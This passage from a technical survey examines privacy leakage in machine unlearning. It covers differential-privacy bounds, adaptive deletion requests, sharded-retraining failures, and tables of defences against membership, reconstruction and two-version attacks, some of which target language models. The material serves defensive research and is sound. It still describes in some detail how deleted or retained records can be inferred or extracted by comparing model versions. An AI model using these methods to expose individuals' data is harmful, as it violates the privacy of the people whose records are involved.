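Differential privacy compares models trained with and without one record. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the inequality above holds for any two datasets that differ in a single record. The most common method, DP-SGD, limits how far each record can move the weights in a training step, then adds random noise.

Because this limit applies to the original model too, it also limits what an attacker can learn from two versions. Suppose a developer trains the original, deletes some records and retrains with fresh randomness, and each training run is ε-differentially private with δ at 0. The two runs are independent, so the probability of getting a particular pair of models is

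P(original) × P(retrained)

If one of the deleted records had never been in the data, the first factor would change by at most e^ε and the second would stay the same, so the bound for a deleted record is ε. A retained record affects both factors, so their product can change by up to e^ε × e^ε = e^(2ε), and the bound is 2ε. With ε at 0.5, the limits are as follows.

| Record | Bound | Largest change in the odds that it was in the data | A 50% suspicion can rise to |
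|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | ε = 0.5 | 1.65 times | 62% |
| Retained | 2ε = 1 | 2.72 times | 73% |

People who stay in the data have weaker protection than those who are removed, and it weakens with every release. After 12 releases, the bound for someone whose record was in all of them is 6, which allows the odds to change by a factor of up to about 400.

The bound for deleted records holds only if the model is actually retrained without them. Gradient ascent uses the deleted record to compute its update, so the unlearned model depends on that record too. The bounds also apply to single records, so the bound for someone who contributed 20 records is 20 times as large.

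If training is private enough, the original model already resembles one trained without any given record. A developer could then ignore a request to delete one record and still satisfy (ε, δ)-unlearning. Chourasia and Shah don't recommend this, because it gives deleted records no more protection than current ones. They propose a looser bound for records still in use and a tighter one for deleted records. After each deletion, the developer continues noisy training on the remaining records, and the noise that protects them also erases what the model learned from the deleted ones.

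For simple models such as logistic regression, they prove that the number of extra steps needed is

4κ × log(bound for current records / bound for deleted records)

where κ measures how unevenly the loss curves in different directions. If κ is 10, protecting deleted records ten times as tightly takes about 92 steps, and a hundred times as tightly takes about 184.

### When people react to the model

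Many unlearning guarantees assume that deletion requests don't depend on the released model, but people may ask for deletion because of what a model reveals about them. Requests that depend on earlier releases are called adaptive. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) reports that definitions ignoring adaptive requests are still popular.

Chourasia and Shah use a small example to show how adaptive deletion requests can expose a deleted record even after perfect retraining. The model is the sum of everyone's numbers. Two people hold −2 and 2, and the attacker wants to know whether a third holds −1 or 1. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks to be deleted. Otherwise, everyone with a positive number does. The retrained sum is 2 if the third person held −1 and −2 if they held 1, so it reveals the deleted number.

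| | Third person holds −1 | Third person holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First published sum | −1 | 1 |
| Numbers deleted | −2 and −1 | 1 and 2 |
| Sum after retraining | 2 | −2 |

The third person has left in both cases. An attacker who knows how people react can still work out that person's number from the second sum, without seeing the first sum or the requests. Something similar could happen if a model exposed one member of a small community and many other members then asked for their data to be deleted. The next model would do poorly on questions about that community, which would be a clue that the exposed person belonged to it.

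Differential privacy helps because people can react only weakly to a record that hardly affects the published model. Chourasia and Shah prove that the bound for deleted records under adaptive requests is at most

bound without adaptive requests + p × differential privacy bound

where p is the number of earlier releases that people could react to. They also prove that some privacy for the remaining records is necessary. If membership attacks work well on people still in the data, no deletion method can fully protect those who leave from the effects of adaptive requests.

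#### Why sharded retraining can fail

SISA is exact only if deletion requests don't depend on how the developer split the data. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which every training record appears twice and the developer divides the data randomly into three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table containing only that shard's records. The majority vote is right when the two copies are in different shards, which happens about two thirds of the time.

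Suppose people now delete exactly the records that the vote gets right. Both copies of every remaining record are in the same shard, so the vote gets all of them wrong. Retraining from scratch would split the data again and bring accuracy back to about two thirds, so the SISA model is easy to distinguish from a retrained one.

Gupta and colleagues found a milder version of this failure in image classifiers when each shard's model was public. They guessed which shard an image was in by checking which model was most confident about it, then deleted images that seemed to come from half the shards. Adding modest noise during training stopped the attack and reduced accuracy slightly. Their formal proof requires far stronger privacy than this noise provides, and they acknowledge that its bounds would not be useful in most realistic settings. The experiment shows that SISA's guarantee can fail but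 doesn't measure how much anyone's data leaks as a result.

Methods that use no randomness, or draw it only after a request arrives, avoid this failure but not the one in the sum example, which involves no randomness.

Saved intermediate results are another weak point. Some methods keep them to speed up later deletions, but they can still depend on a deleted record. Chourasia and Shah prove that such a method can meet the guarantee for each release and still reveal the whole record over many releases. A developer should therefore delete or update every saved result that the record influenced.

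### How training defences performed

Differential privacy stopped DVIA, the two-version attack on retained images, but made the classifiers much less accurate. *Dual-View Inference Attack* reports that the attack's accuracy after retraining fell from 82–94% to 51–53%, where guessing would score 50%. The classifiers' accuracy on new images fell by 33 to 43 percentage points. The paper reports only one noise level, so it doesn't show whether less noise would have been enough to stop the attack.

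The paper also dismisses early stopping, which ends training before the model has fully memorised its data, as a poor compromise. That seems right on CIFAR-10, but on the house-number photos, stopping ALLCNN after 10 passes instead of 200 lowered the attack's accuracy from 82% to 63%, while the model's own accuracy fell only from about 93% to 88%. That may be a good trade for a company that can't accept the drawbacks of differential privacy.

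*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* compares three defences against TC-UMIA, an attack that sorts records into retained, deleted and unseen. The defences are returning only labels, dropout and differential privacy. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training so that the model memorises less, and here it switches off 95% of the neurons in one part of the network. The table gives the attack's overall F1 score, which would be about 33 for guessing, and the model's accuracy on test data. The first two datasets contain images, and the third contains sentences that Pythia-70m classifies by sentiment.

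| Defence | CIFAR-10: attack | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CINIC-10: attack | CINIC-10: accuracy | Sentences: attack | Sentences: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 68.0 | 77.2 | 55.6 | 73.7 | 46.3 |
| Labels only | 53.3 | 68.0 | 62.5 | 55.6 | 66.3 | 46.3 |
| Dropout | 43.9 | 63.2 | 58.4 | 54.9 | 49.7 | 42.1 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 5 | 34.6 | 49.8 | 35.1 | 46.8 | 34.1 | 31.2 |
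| Differential privacy, ε = 2 | 33.7 | 47.0 | 34.9 | 40.1 | 29.4 | 27.8 |

The paper concludes that dropout offers the best balance. On CINIC-10, it lowered the attack's score by 19 points and reduced accuracy by less than one point. But dropout provides no formal guarantee, and the attack still performed well above guessing on all three datasets.

Differential privacy brought the attack's success close to that of guessing, even though the formal guarantee was weak. At ε = 5, the bound allows the odds to change by a factor of about 148 for a deleted record and about 22,000 for a retained one. The protection in this test probably came from reduced memorisation, since the private model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was almost the same on its training data (51.0%) as on test data (49.8%). The bound does not rule out leakage that a stronger attack might still find.

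For logistic regression, Chen and colleagues found that publishing only the three highest probabilities barely affected their attack, and the AUC stayed above 0.96. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, lowered the AUC from about 0.97 to between 0.61 and 0.65. An attacker who worked out the constant could reverse the scaling, so this defence may stop only attackers who don't adapt. Differential privacy with ε = 4.64 lowered the AUC to between 0.51 and 0.52.

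#### Blurring the reconstructed image

To prevent reconstruction from published weights, the developer can alter the unlearned model before releasing it. Hu and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 models that had unlearned a single image. They scored how different the reconstructed image looked from the real one, and treated images scoring 0.5 or more as too blurred to be useful. Accuracy is relative to the unlearned model without a defence.

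| Change before release | Difference from real image | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Medium noise in the update | 0.49 | 93% |
| Removing 80% of the weights | 0.48 | 83% |
| Removing 90% of the weights | 0.56 | 59% |
| Further training on 100 other images, learning rate 0.001 | 0.50 | 117% |
| Further training on 100 other images, learning rate 0.005 | 0.56 | 106% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that all these defences greatly reduce accuracy, but further training improved accuracy at both of these settings. The original models had room to improve because they had trained on few images, so a well-trained model might not become more accurate. The attack also wasn't adapted to the defence. The attack in *WARP*, which filters out the influence of retained data, might recover more.

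#### Training against the attacker

Some methods include an attack in the unlearning process itself. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Machine Unlearning*, alternate between two steps. One step moves the model's answers towards those of a small model trained on a fifth of the retain set, while keeping the unlearned model accurate on retained data. The other runs Chen and colleagues' two-version attack on the deleted records and adjusts the weights to minimise

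|attack's estimated probability of deletion − 0.5|

The result ranges from 0, when the attack has no confidence in its guess, to 0.5, when it has full confidence. On census data, it was about 0.5 after retraining and below 0.1 with the new method. On three image datasets, the new method lowered it to about 0.2. The new method's accuracy was usually close to retraining's. When the team deleted 1% of the house-number photos, for example, accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 89.8% for retraining.

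The method may replace one leak with another. An ordinary membership attack classed 48% to 62% of deleted records as training data after retraining, but at most 4% after the new method. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of better removal. But if the attack still classes about half of unseen records as training data, the much lower rate for deleted records makes them stand out. Someone with only the new model could then guess that records classed as "not training data" were deleted and the rest were unseen, and would be right about 75% of the time on an equal mix of the two. Liu and colleagues don't report the rate for unseen records, so this leak remains a possibility.

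The method also comes with a proof that limits the attacker's success, but the proof assumes that the attack's average output is already 0.5, which is what the method is supposed to achieve. The proof is therefore no substitute for differential privacy, and a different attack might work better than the one used in training.

Adversarially trained unlearning applies the same idea to hostile prompts. AdvNPO and AdvRMU, Yuan and colleagues' versions of NPO and RMU, repeatedly search during training for a disturbance to the model's internal activity that brings back the forgotten answer, then adjust the weights so that the answer stays hidden despite it. Qian and colleagues tested these methods in PrivUB, along with defences against later fine-tuning and two-version attacks. They found that existing defences had limited effect overall, although hostile inputs were easier to resist than changes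 to the model.

One defence against fine-tuning trains the model so that small changes to its weights don't undo the unlearning. It gave some protection when the attacker had few examples of the forgotten material, but much less as the number grew. A defence that works in tests with few examples may therefore fail against an attacker who has many.

### Which attacks practical measures block

Withdrawing the old version stops attacks that need to send it new queries, including Wu and colleagues' text extraction and the form of TRACE that uses only probabilities. According to *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026), compliance rules typically require developers to take the original offline as soon as they have updated it. Attackers may already have saved the old model's answers or downloaded its weights, so the paper is too optimistic in claiming that withdrawal entirely eliminates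 comparison between the two versions. Withdrawal also does not prevent residual leakage from the new model, which is the paper's subject.

Withholding probabilities blocks the same text-extraction attacks and weakens simple membership tests. It doesn't stop the label-only attacks described earlier, though a limit on similar queries would make them harder. Neither measure prevents someone from noticing which questions a language model refuses.

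Batching deletions makes it harder to tell whose record caused a change. It helps most against reconstruction from simple models. With image classifiers, Hu and colleagues could still pick out five readable images after an approximate method had removed 128 at once. Results for larger deletions were mixed against membership attacks. Data protection law also limits how long a deletion request can wait for a batch, typically to about a month.

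Batching has another drawback, which Cianfarani and Cohen illustrate with the example of a man called Bob. A company lets people test a model and request deletion before it publishes the weights. Bob finds that the model doesn't reveal his data, so he makes no request. The company then processes everyone else's requests together, and the published model does reveal his data. If the company had updated a hosted model after each request, Bob could have noticed the change and asked for deletion himself.

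An audit of retained data before release could find people whose records became easier to identify after other people's data was deleted. Qian and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 without a random 10% of its data and found this effect in many of the retained images. A small random sample could easily miss the worst cases, so the auditor should compare every retained record's exposure before and after the deletion, with a second model trained on the unchanged data as a control. This would take too much computing power for a large language model, but gradient similarity could narrow down the records to check.

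If the audit finds someone newly exposed, deleting that person's record too may expose someone else, as in the onion effect. It may be safer to delay the release and retrain with more noise or fewer passes over the data, then check that the change hasn't made predictions worse for small groups.
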